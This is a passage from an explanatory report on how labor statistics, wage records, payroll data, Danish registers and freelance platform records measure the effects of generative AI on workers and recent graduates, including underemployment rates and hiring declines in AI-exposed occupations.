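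Pay data cover even fewer workers. There are about 1.8 million software developers, so a sample of 50,000 workers would include roughly 560 of them. Only about a quarter of those are asked about earnings in a given month, which leaves about 140 before any split by age or experience.

A large sample of the whole workforce has the opposite problem, because harm to a small group barely affects the average. If 2 million of 160 million workers each lose five hours a week, average weekly hours fall by 0.0625, or just under four minutes. Official tables usually round average hours to the nearest tenth, which is six minutes, so the change might not appear.

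The same loss of hours could raise U-6 sharply or leave it unchanged, depending on how many hours people worked before. If all 2 million went from 38 hours to 33 and said that work was slack, U-6 would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. If they went from 45 hours to 40, it would not change.

### Missing answers and missing workers

The share of sampled households that take part in the CPS fell from about 90 percent in 2013 to about 70 percent in 2024. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, warns that the decline may make the survey less representative. The Census Bureau gives some respondents more weight so that the sample matches the population by traits such as age and sex. This works well only if the people who don't answer have similar jobs to those who do. People who work irregular shifts may be harder to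 reach, in which case the survey would understate how common those shifts are.

The series also has no data for October 2025, because the federal government shutdown prevented that month's survey and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect the data afterward. Dominski and colleagues had to base their figures for the last quarter of 2025 on November and December. The gap is a bigger problem for studies of month-to-month changes, since one missing survey removes two comparisons, September to October and October to November.

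Respondents report pay from memory, and the respondent is often the worker's spouse or parent. People tend to round, and rounding a $25 hourly wage to the nearest dollar can hide a 2 percent cut. Beech also notes that the earnings data do not distinguish employees from independent contractors. People who report being self-employed are not asked the regular earnings questions, while contractors who report being employees are counted as employees.

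Interviewers ask about second jobs and their hours, but someone who does a few online tasks in the evening may not think of that as a job, and the person answering for the household may not know about it. The survey is therefore least reliable for people whose work has become fragmented.

### The UK and EU surveys

The UK Labour Force Survey interviews people five times at three-month intervals, so it follows them for a year without the CPS's long gap, but with less frequent interviews. It also defines underemployment more broadly than the US does. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, counts adults who want more hours, could start them within two weeks and work no more than 48 hours a week. A worker whose week has shrunk from 45 hours to 40 can therefore count as underemployed in Britain but not in U-6.

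That better definition has been of limited use because the survey's response rate fell below 20 percent in 2023. In October that year, the office suspended its usual estimates from the survey.

National statistical offices collect data for the EU survey throughout the year under common rules. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses the data to publish a "labour market slack" figure, which combines unemployed people, part-time workers who want more hours and two groups on the edge of the labor force. The figure again excludes full-time workers who have lost hours, unless their new schedule counts as part time. Countries choose their own interview patterns, which makes it harder to follow individual workers in the same way across the EU.

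## Counting graduates in jobs that need no degree

None of the official rates counts graduates in jobs that need no degree, but researchers can count them with CPS data. Most call this "underemployment", in the skill-related sense. In *Rethinking Underemployment*, Strohl, Morris and colleagues (2026) found that recent US estimates range from 25 to 52 percent of graduates, depending on the method. The methods differ mostly in which jobs they classify as needing a degree.

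### Three ways to decide who is overqualified

One way to count these graduates is to rate how much education each occupation requires. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics assign each occupation the education people typically need to enter it, using eight levels from no credential to a doctorate. They combine survey data with advice from employers, unions and education experts. O\*NET instead surveys people who do the job about what education it requires.

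Researchers can also judge whether a graduate is overqualified by looking at the education of others in the same occupation. Under one rule, the graduate is not overqualified if more than half of those workers have a bachelor's degree. A looser rule requires only that graduates outnumber workers with a high school education or less and also outnumber those with some college or a two-year degree. Strohl and colleagues tried both rules because only about 36 percent of the workforce has a bachelor's degree, too few to form a majority in every occupation where employers want that degree.

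The third option is to ask workers themselves, for example whether they use the skills they learned in college.

Suppose a history graduate runs the office of an engineering firm, managing the director's calendar, the suppliers and two junior clerks. The Census Bureau might classify the job under any of three occupations, depending on how the graduate describes it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics rates all three as needing only a high school diploma. The first three rows of the table give data from Strohl and colleagues on the education of full-time workers aged 25 to 54, and the rest show the results of applying the rules to this graduate.

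| | Secretary or administrative assistant | Executive assistant | Office supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| Some college or two-year degree | 44% | 37% | 39% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| By entry requirement | Overqualified | Overqualified | Overqualified |
| By majority of coworkers | Overqualified | Too close to call | Overqualified |
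| By largest group of coworkers | Overqualified | Not overqualified | Overqualified |

Under the largest-group rule, a promotion from executive assistant to office supervisor would make the graduate overqualified, by a margin of one percentage point.

If an interviewer asked whether the job used the graduate's skills, the graduate might say yes because it involves writing contracts and planning a budget. A colleague with the same duties who had hoped to become a curator might say no. Of the three methods, only this question concerns what a person does at work, but the answers also depend on expectations.

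Comparisons with coworkers also rely on a standard that changes over time. The share of secretaries and administrative assistants with a bachelor's degree rose from 9 percent in 1990 to 35 percent in 2023, according to AEI, a US think tank. This may be because employers want more skill or because graduates can't find anything better. If the share passes 50 percent, the majority rule will count every secretary with a degree as well matched, even if the work has not changed. So if AI pushed enough graduates into clerical jobs, this measure could eventually show less skill-related underemployment.

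### The New York Fed's rate

The most widely used US series comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which updates it every quarter. The New York Fed (2026) combines the CPS with O\*NET in four steps:

1. Take people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, leaving out anyone enrolled in school.
2. Look up each person's occupation in O\*NET. It is a "college job" if at least 50 percent of the people working in it say that a bachelor's degree is necessary, and a "non-college job" otherwise.
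3. Calculate the share of these graduates working in non-college jobs.
4. Adjust for the season and average over three months.

The same calculation for ages 22 to 65 gives a rate for all graduates. Both include people with master's degrees and doctorates.

The 50 percent cutoff makes the rate sensitive to small changes in survey answers from a few large occupations. Suppose 5 percent of young graduates work in an occupation where 49 percent of workers call a degree necessary. If that figure rises to 51 percent when O\*NET next surveys the occupation, the rate drops by 5 percentage points even though nobody has changed jobs.

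At the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, the rate for recent graduates was 40.3 percent, below its pre-pandemic level, according to the New York Fed. It reached 42.5 percent at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020, then fell to 41.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates* (Wildavsky, 2026) gives 42 percent for June. The third-quarter figure was 42.5 percent again, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

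The rate has risen by 2.2 points since late 2023. A random sample of 2,000 graduates would have a margin of error of about that size, so part of the rise could be noise, and changes from one quarter to the next mean very little. Strohl and colleagues put the range since 1990 at 38 to 48 percent, so today's rate is in the lower half. The rate for all graduates, at about 34 percent, is closer to the top of its range of 31 to 35 percent.

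In the third quarter of 2026, unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2 percent while the share in non-college jobs rose slightly. We would expect this pattern if graduates were settling for worse jobs, but a half-point change is too small to establish that they were.

A non-college job can still be a good one. The New York Fed used to publish separate figures for graduates in "good non-college jobs" and "low-wage jobs", but dropped them from its update for the third quarter of 2023. Since then, researchers studying AI have been unable to use the rate to tell whether overqualified graduates are moving from, say, insurance sales to waiting tables.

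### The claim that half of new graduates are overqualified

*Talent Disrupted* (2024), from the Burning Glass Institute and Strada Institute for the Future of Work, found a higher rate, with 52 percent of graduates overqualified one year after finishing college and 45 percent after ten years. The share overqualified a decade later was 73 percent among graduates who started out overqualified and 21 percent among those who started in a college-level job.

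The researchers used online career profiles, which record a person's degree and successive jobs. To classify an occupation, they averaged three measures: the education of people working in it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' entry requirement, and the share of job postings in which employers ask for a degree. This gave the same classification as the Bureau's requirements alone.

People in professional jobs are more likely to post a profile. General managers with a bachelor's degree were about four times as common in the profiles as in census data, while retail salespeople were about half as common. The researchers weighted the profiles to correct for this. Weighting fixes the mix of occupations, but retail salespeople who keep a profile may still differ from those who don't.

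According to Strada, skill-related underemployment in the first job was 43 percent in the study's 2018 predecessor. The increase to 52 percent does not establish a trend, because the researchers changed their weighting between the two studies.

Wildavsky's main objection is that the study leaves out everyone who went on to a graduate degree, about 38 percent of people with a bachelor's degree, so the ten-year figure omits lawyers and doctors. The study discloses this exclusion, but its headline finding refers simply to "graduates", and many news reports repeated the finding without mentioning the exclusion.

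A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Five years after graduating, 10 percent of people with a master's in mathematics or statistics were overqualified, as were 34 percent of those with one in a less mathematical business field. If the average for everyone with a graduate degree were 25 percent, the ten-year rate for all graduates would be:

0.62 × 45 + 0.38 × 25 = 37 percent

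That is well below 45 percent but still a lot of people. The omission should affect the one-year figure less, because few people finish a graduate degree within a year.

Strada had already explained in the FAQ for *Talent Disrupted* (2024) that its estimates exceed the New York Fed's mainly because they cover only people whose highest degree is a bachelor's. It agreed that skill-related underemployment is considerably lower among people with advanced degrees. This explanation is plausible, since Strohl and colleagues also left out people with graduate degrees, used the Bureau's entry requirements, and found that 47 percent of graduates aged 22 and 23 were overqualified.

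Their own criticism is that entry requirements are the wrong standard, because one occupation can contain both simple and demanding jobs. They applied four rules to the same group, full-time, year-round workers aged 25 to 54 with only a bachelor's degree:

| Rule | Share overqualified |
|---|---|
| Entry requirement | 37% |
| Majority of coworkers | 32% |
| Largest group of coworkers | 24% |
| Entry requirement, with an exception for high pay | 22% |

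The exception for high pay is based on the assumption that employers pay more for skills they use. Each extra year of education typically adds about 10 percent to earnings, so a graduate in a high school-level occupation does not count as overqualified if they earn at least 40 percent more than high school graduates in such jobs. For example, advertising sales agents with a bachelor's degree earn 78 percent more than those with only a high school diploma.

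This correction makes sense for some occupations, but pay is an imperfect measure of skill. Graduates may earn more because they live in expensive cities or were already more capable before college. The result also probably depends a lot on the exact threshold, since the typical graduate in a high school-level occupation earns 38 percent more, just below it.

Strohl and colleagues also point out that the 52 percent figure refers to people who graduated in 2011–12 and had jobs in 2013. News articles about the current job market were still citing it in the fall of 2026, although those graduates started work almost a decade before ChatGPT was released.

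### Whether graduates of exposed degrees are leaving their fields

If AI were making graduate jobs harder to get, more people with degrees in fields such as computer science should be doing other kinds of work. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, looked for this shift in the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau conducts this survey of about 3.5 million households each year and asks graduates what they studied.

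Researchers sorted 39 groups of degrees by AI exposure, using the occupations that graduates aged 22 to 27 held between 2009 and 2019. A computer science graduate who now works in a shop therefore still counts as highly exposed, whereas a comparison based on current occupation would classify them by the shop job.

For each degree, Eckhardt and Goldschlag identified the three most common occupation groups in 2015–2019 and calculated what share of young graduates worked in them in later years. The share changed little for computer science, for the degrees most exposed to AI as a whole, and for all degrees. Among computer science graduates, the share in computer and mathematical occupations in 2023 and 2024 was less than one percentage point below its pre-pandemic average.

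They also measured how far the mix of occupations had shifted by adding up the absolute changes in each occupation's share. For example, if the shares of a degree's graduates working in computing, management and sales went from 60, 20 and 20 percent to 55, 20 and 25 percent, the total would be 10 percentage points. For computer science graduates, this measure has been fairly stable in recent years.

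The finding is good evidence against a large exodus by 2024, when the data end, but it does not rule out a move to worse jobs. The analysis uses only 24 broad occupation groups, so a graduate who expected to write software but answers calls at a help desk still counts as working in a computer occupation. For computer science, one of the three usual groups is office and administrative support, so a graduate who becomes a data entry clerk also counts as following a normal path. Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest that some graduates may be holding out for work in their field, and these graduates would appear as unemployed.

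### Why a high rate is not evidence of an AI effect

The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* reports that the share of recent graduates in non-college jobs has stayed around 40 percent for decades. A rate of 42.5 percent would be unremarkable even if generative AI did not exist. Strohl argues that researchers need to agree on a "natural rate" of skill-related underemployment, like the one economists estimate for unemployment, before they can call any level unusually high.

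Even a rise has several possible causes. Colleges can produce more graduates in a field than employers want, and in a weak labor market people accept jobs they would otherwise refuse. EPI attributes much of the recent trouble to low hiring across all industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and takes this as a sign that AI is not to blame. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because AI could still be adding to the slowdown in exposed occupations, where Ahn and Carollo found that job finding had declined most.

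An increase concentrated among graduates whose degrees usually lead to exposed occupations would be more informative. The New York Fed publishes rates by major only once a year. Its February 2026 release used data from 2024, so on the same schedule a change among the class of 2026 would not appear until 2028. Researchers can make similar comparisons with other outcomes, as a Census study does for graduates' pay.

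### Jobs that keep their title but lose their skilled tasks

Suppose a bank employs 100 graduates as financial analysts to build forecasts and write reports. It then gives both tasks to AI, and the analysts spend their days checking figures and pasting them into slides. Their occupation code stays the same, so the New York Fed still counts all 100 as having college jobs.

O\*NET's next survey of the occupation might detect the change, but analysts who needed a degree to get hired may well keep answering that the job requires one. The Burning Glass Institute and Strada Institute for the Future of Work warn that long-serving workers' answers can skew these surveys, and that O\*NET updates can lag behind fast-changing technical jobs. Comparing the analysts with their coworkers would not help either, because the coworkers still have their degrees. If O\*NET reclassified the occupation, every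 analyst in the country would be counted as overqualified in the same quarter, including those who still build forecasts.

Earlier Georgetown research, which Strohl and colleagues cite, attributed roughly two-thirds of the growth in education requirements to changes within occupations. If skill downgrading follows a similar pattern, most of it will happen within occupations and won't affect the New York Fed's rate.

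The rate misses improvements for the same reason. An office administrator who now uses AI to draft contracts and forecast the budget may be doing graduate-level work, but the New York Fed will count that person as underemployed as long as the occupation stays below the 50 percent cutoff.

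## Payroll, wage and graduation records

US employers must report each worker's pay to state governments. These reports cover nearly everyone on a payroll and don't rely on anyone's memory, so researchers can use them to study groups with too few people in the Current Population Survey (CPS), such as those who finished a computer science degree last year. The wage reports show worse outcomes than household surveys do. Graduates of the most AI-exposed majors have become less likely to find work straight away, and those who do find it earn less. But the reports contain very little about the jobs themselves.

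### How wage reports become LEHD data

Almost every private employer files a report with its state each quarter, listing its employees and the total it paid each of them. The state uses the reports to calculate unemployment benefits and sends copies to the Census Bureau. The Bureau replaces Social Security numbers with anonymous codes and links each worker's records across quarters, employers and states. It then adds the worker's age and sex and the employer's industry and location. The result is the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) data.

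LEHD also follows people who move house, whom the CPS loses, because reports from different states end up under the same code.

Wage reports don't include what people studied. Colleges and state education systems supply that information to the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes program, in graduation records that list each person's major and graduation date. The Bureau matches these records to LEHD, so researchers can start from a list of graduates and look up what each one earned, in any industry. Graduates whom nobody hired stay in the data with no recorded pay.

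### Scoring majors and comparing graduating classes

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, used these linked records to find out how graduates' first jobs changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They first gave each major an AI exposure score, based on the occupations its recent graduates worked in before large language models spread:

major's score = sum over occupations of (share of graduates in the occupation × the occupation's score)

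Suppose 60 percent of a major's graduates become software developers (exposure score 0.8), 30 percent become managers (0.5) and 10 percent work in shops (0.2). The major's score is the weighted average, 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.65. The shares come from the earlier period, so the score stays fixed for later classes.

The result could depend on how the researchers scored the occupations, so they used four measures, which McClure (2026) lists in *Graduation Disruption*. The main one applies the half-the-time test that Ahn and Carollo also used. The others are based on an occupation's core tasks, how much people use the AI model Claude for its tasks, and the share of a major's graduates who work in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

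Orr and colleagues then ranked the majors and divided them into tenths. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

Finally, they compared successive graduating classes, using 2022 as the benchmark. Suppose 80 percent of 2022 graduates in both exposed and less exposed majors found work in their first quarter, and in a later class 74 percent did in exposed majors and 79 percent in the others. The estimated change is (74 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −5 percentage points. Subtracting the change in less exposed majors removes anything that affects all graduates equally, such as a general hiring slowdown, but not a slump confined to the industries that hire computer scientists.

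### Lower starting pay and a move into retail

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026) estimates that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent among graduates in the tenth of majors most exposed to AI. It also finds smaller declines in employment for other exposed majors. The researchers compare the earnings loss to that from graduating into a large recession, although there was no recession at the time.

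A graduate again counts as employed if any covered employer paid them in the quarter after graduation, even for one weekend of bar work. The 5-point fall therefore reflects only graduates with no payroll job in that quarter. Many others probably took short or part-time jobs and count as employed.

The earnings figure uses a stricter definition, "full-quarter" pay, according to Gioino (2026) in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*. In LEHD data that usually means pay from an employer that also paid the worker in the quarters before and after. This keeps someone who started work in the last week of September from looking badly paid, but it also leaves out people who go from one short job to the next, whose work is the least secure.

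About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hire these graduates, and the rest came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries. For example, if 80 of 100 graduates earn $22,000 a quarter at software and consulting firms and the other 20 earn $12,000 at shops and restaurants, the average is $20,000. If 13 of them move from the first group to the second, the average falls to $18,700. If pay in both groups then drops by $1,300, the average falls to $17,400, which is 13 percent below where it started.

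Some graduates are surely ringing up groceries and bussing tables, as Gioino describes, but LEHD records the employer's industry, not the worker's occupation. It counts a programmer at a supermarket chain's head office under retail and a receptionist at a software company under information. The shift toward retail and restaurants is good evidence of skill downgrading only because most jobs in those industries don't require a degree.

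The losses shrink with time since graduation. People who entered the labor market after ChatGPT also change jobs more often, which is consistent with taking a poor first job and then moving to a better one. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes the paper's conclusion that the most exposed graduates had not fully recovered by the end of the data. It is too soon to know whether they will recover fully.

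Hill also points out that earnings in the most exposed majors had started to weaken before ChatGPT's release. If, for example, those earnings had already been falling by 2 percent a year relative to other majors and would have kept doing so, that trend would account for about 4 points of a 13 percent fall over two years. The timing of the later, steeper decline makes AI a plausible cause, but the end of the tech hiring boom is also plausible.

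The study reports changes in pay but not levels, so McClure looked up the New York Fed's pay figures by major. They show that computing graduates still earn more than most others early in their careers, so a large percentage fall doesn't make these degrees a bad choice.

### Why household surveys missed it

Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, but they looked at all majors together. Employment could still have fallen by 5 points among graduates in the most exposed majors. If those majors account for a fifth of graduates, such a fall lowers employment among all graduates by 1 point. A comparison of two samples of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so it can't reliably detect a change that small.

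The two studies also count different things. A graduate with no wage record has no US payroll job, but may be in graduate school, working abroad or freelancing rather than unemployed.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, finds that graduates' usual occupations hardly changed through 2024. The sample's age range probably explains this result. It covers ages 22 to 27, or about six graduating classes, so a change that affected only the newest class would appear about a sixth as large. The older graduates had also found their first jobs before ChatGPT existed.

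### One quarterly total with several explanations

The biggest gap in LEHD data is that they contain neither hours nor occupation. Suppose a graduate in an earlier class earned $20,000 in a quarter and a similar graduate now earns $17,400. There are 13 weeks in a quarter, so any of these jobs would fit:

| | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Pay for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier graduate, software developer | 40 | $38.46 | $20,000 |
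| Software developer on lower pay | 40 | $33.46 | $17,400 |
| Software developer on shorter hours | 34.8 | $38.46 | $17,400 |
| Help-desk worker on long hours | 48 | $27.88 | $17,400 |

LEHD contains only the last column. The second developer has taken a 13 percent pay cut. The third works five fewer hours a week and may be in time-related underemployment, or may have chosen shorter hours. The help-desk worker has moved to less skilled work, works longer hours for the same pay, and has lost 28 percent in hourly pay.

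These cases need different remedies, and even the size of the harm is unclear. A few states already collect hours, and there are plans to add hours and job titles to wage records more widely. Until that happens, the 13 percent figure shows that exposed graduates' first jobs pay less in total, but not which part of the job got worse.

Averages can also change because the people included in them change. The 13 percent loss compares only graduates who had jobs. If the 5 percent who dropped out of that group would have been the lowest earners, the true loss is larger. If they were holding out for well-paid jobs that earlier graduates would have got, the average for those in work is lower than it would be with them included.

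### Fewer young people hired in exposed industries

Tucker, who co-wrote the study of majors, had already used LEHD to examine hiring. His *You're (not) Hired* (2026) draws on the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, public tables that the Census Bureau builds from LEHD, and covers workers aged 22 to 24. Because the tables don't list occupations, he compared industries with different exposure to AI within each state.

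Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, but remained stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was a sharp and lasting drop in hiring that began immediately. A few sectors dominate the exposed group, but Tucker found the same association across most of the economy.

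By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but that rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had shrunk. An industry that has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 a quarter has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it later has 880 and hires 176, the rate is still 20 percent, but 24 fewer young people find a job there each quarter.

Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries slowed only slightly. This is consistent with the 13 percent fall for graduates, because half of that fall came from people who ended up in other industries. A computer science graduate working in a restaurant, for example, lowers average earnings for computer science graduates without affecting average pay at software firms.

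Grouping by industry is crude because a bank's cashiers, cleaners and programmers all get the same score, so the comparison probably understates what happened in the most exposed occupations. Tucker also found some evidence that hiring and employment trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. Even so, replacement hiring of younger workers fell abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with that of older workers in the same industries. That was surprisingly fast, since few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months.

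### Payrolls of large employers

Payroll companies' records include job titles, which LEHD lacks, and are available sooner. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. The paper's August 2026 revision follows the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

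They found no widespread job loss. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6 percent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure is the gap between them:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

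Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their peers' employment. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the paper led with 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing the old 13 percent with the new 19 percent would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

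As in Tucker's data, employment fell because employers hired fewer young workers. Young workers in exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and that employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

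#### Base pay hardly changed

New hires' starting pay, adjusted for inflation, had no clear relationship with AI exposure. Among workers who stayed with the same firm, pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, but the differences were small and not specific to young workers.

This is some evidence that employers have responded by hiring fewer people rather than cutting pay. However, the pay figure is base salary, which leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. For example, a developer might get $100,000 in salary, a $10,000 bonus and $30,000 in shares. If the employer halves the bonus and the shares, total pay falls 14 percent, from $140,000 to $120,000, but base pay doesn't change. These extras are largest in well-paid exposed jobs and are the easiest part of pay to cut.

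LEHD totals do include bonuses, which might be why the two sources disagree. Some of the fall in graduates' pay within industries could come from smaller bonuses, and some from shorter hours or less skilled junior jobs. Neither source can separate these causes.

#### How far the 19 percent applies elsewhere

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. The most important for measurement is that the gap between more and less exposed occupations is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the difference was not statistically significant.

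The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19 percent figure is therefore believable for white-collar firms but should not be applied to the whole economy. Some of the young people missing from ADP's clients may also have gone to small firms and startups, which the sample mostly lacks.

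In the sample that goes back to 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths also shrinks, from 18 points to 9, when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is hard to know which figure is better. The adjustment is correct if the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, since that is a separate cause. But if AI mostly replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

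Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT, growing unusually fast in 2020 and then falling back. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their relative position of 2018 and 2019. They have kept falling since, so the end of the pandemic boom can't explain the whole decline.

Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample. The researchers fill in what they can from the same worker's other months, and say this makes little difference.

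### Danish records with hours and AI use

Neither LEHD nor the ADP data show who uses AI. Danish records come much closer to what is needed. The tax authorities collect monthly earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every employee, and Statistics Denmark can link these records to surveys through each person's identity number.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and customer support staff. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who use AI chatbots with similar people who don't, before and after November 2022, and followed both groups' records until December 2024.

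The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result also holds for daily chatbot users and for people who say AI has made them much more productive. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, so the newer bound is slightly weaker.

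For the average chatbot user, the Danish study can rule out two of the explanations in the table above, because the registers contain both pay and hours. Neither hourly pay nor recorded hours fell by more than 2 percent. Danish pay could have changed, since most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employer every year and firms can hire and fire about as easily as in the US.

About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promote AI have taken on new tasks, such as checking the software's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers. Such moves are still too rare to raise average earnings. AI might help some people into better jobs, but those who learn new tools early might have moved up anyway.

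#### The same decline at firms that don't promote AI

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the ADP data. Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces and found that those that encourage chatbot use had not reduced their hiring or employment of young people relative to those that don't.

This is the best evidence so far against the simple account that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors, but it has some weaknesses. An employer that hasn't introduced AI yet may still put off hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon. AI could also affect both firms that have adopted it and firms that haven't, for example if clients everywhere start writing their own marketing copy. The comparison would then find no difference, because both groups would have declined together. The data also end in December 2024, so they don't cover the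 effects of more capable AI agents since then.

The comparison of workers has a similar limit. The survey includes only people who had already worked in one of the 11 occupations. The study therefore measures what happens to people who use AI at work, and is not designed to cover, for example, a journalism graduate who never gets a job at a newspaper.

An average near zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any single occupation, so large offsetting effects between occupations are unlikely. Gains and losses could still cancel out within an occupation, as with the two hypothetical office clerks in a model like Freund and Mann's.

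### Blind spots of employer records

The three sources have different gaps:

| | LEHD | ADP sample | Danish registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Quarterly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Pay | Total for the quarter | Base salary | Monthly earnings |
| Hours | No | Full-time workers only | Yes |
| Occupation | No | Yes, with gaps | Yes |
| AI use | No | No | Yes, for people surveyed |
| Freelance work | No | No | No |

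People who are never hired are the hardest to study. ADP's records start with a person's first payday, so they omit a 23-year-old who applied to its clients and was never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can see that there are fewer young workers than expected, but not what the missing ones are doing. They might be studying, unemployed, or working at a restaurant that uses another payroll company. Retail and restaurants, where many exposed graduates have ended up, are among the industries that the ADP sample covers least well. Linking LEHD to graduation records is the best solution so far, because it starts from the graduates. But it covers only people who finish a degree at a participating college, so it leaves out the young workers without degrees who account for much of the decline in Dominski and colleagues' results.

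If an employer cuts an assistant's week from 40 hours to 20, the assistant leaves ADP's full-time sample and employment appears to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included part-time and temporary workers, so such cuts probably don't drive the 19 percent gap. But a count of workers can't show that someone's hours have halved. LEHD would record the drop in pay but not the reason for it.

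Task fragmentation mostly removes people from these records. Suppose a publisher dismisses a staff translator and then pays the same person per page to correct machine translations. LEHD shows that the staff job ended, but the translator's new income appears in no employer's wage report. If the translator also works a few shifts at a café, the café wages are the only earnings recorded.

Quarterly totals hide income volatility too, because swings from month to month within a quarter disappear in the total.

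Skill downgrading within a job may not show up even in the Danish registers, because the job title, hours and pay can all stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard had to ask workers to learn about their new tasks.

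## Records from online freelance platforms

Clients find, hire and pay freelancers through websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, so these sites have detailed records of freelance work that payroll data leave out. Within months of ChatGPT's release, these records provided some of the earliest evidence that generative AI was reducing demand for certain kinds of work.

### What a platform records

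A client posts a job with a description, a list of skills and a budget or hourly rate. Freelancers send proposals with a price. If the client hires one of them, the client pays through the site and leaves a rating. The platform therefore has a dated record of what clients wanted, what they offered, how many people applied, who got the job and what that person earned.

Outside researchers usually get only part of a platform's records. Job postings show demand but not employment. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) reports that clients on one large platform hired someone for only about a quarter of postings. Freelancers' profiles show completed jobs and earnings, but not the jobs that clients stopped posting.

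Effects may appear on platforms first because contracts are short. A client who starts using AI to write product descriptions can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone. Ordinary jobs change more slowly, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, because contracts are rigid and AI can't take over all of their tasks, such as meetings and managing staff. An office worker who spends a fifth of the week writing may lose that fifth and keep the job, whereas a freelancer who only writes may lose all their work, so percentages from platforms can't be applied to ordinary employment.

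### Fewer jobs in 2023

The best-known studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compare work that early chatbots could do with work they couldn't, before and after the release, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers up to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected fields.

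In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted 1.2 million fixed-price postings up to July 2023 and compared writing, software and engineering with data entry, video and audio work. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted over 3 million postings up to September 2023 into 116 groups by skill. They called a group "substitutable" if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert, and compared these groups with ones where language models were of little help.

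| | Number of jobs | Price per job | Monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | 2% fewer per freelancer | No direct data | 5.2% lower |
| Demirci and colleagues | 21% fewer postings | Higher for the jobs that remained | No data |
| Teutloff and colleagues | 24% fewer postings | No significant change in budgets | No data |

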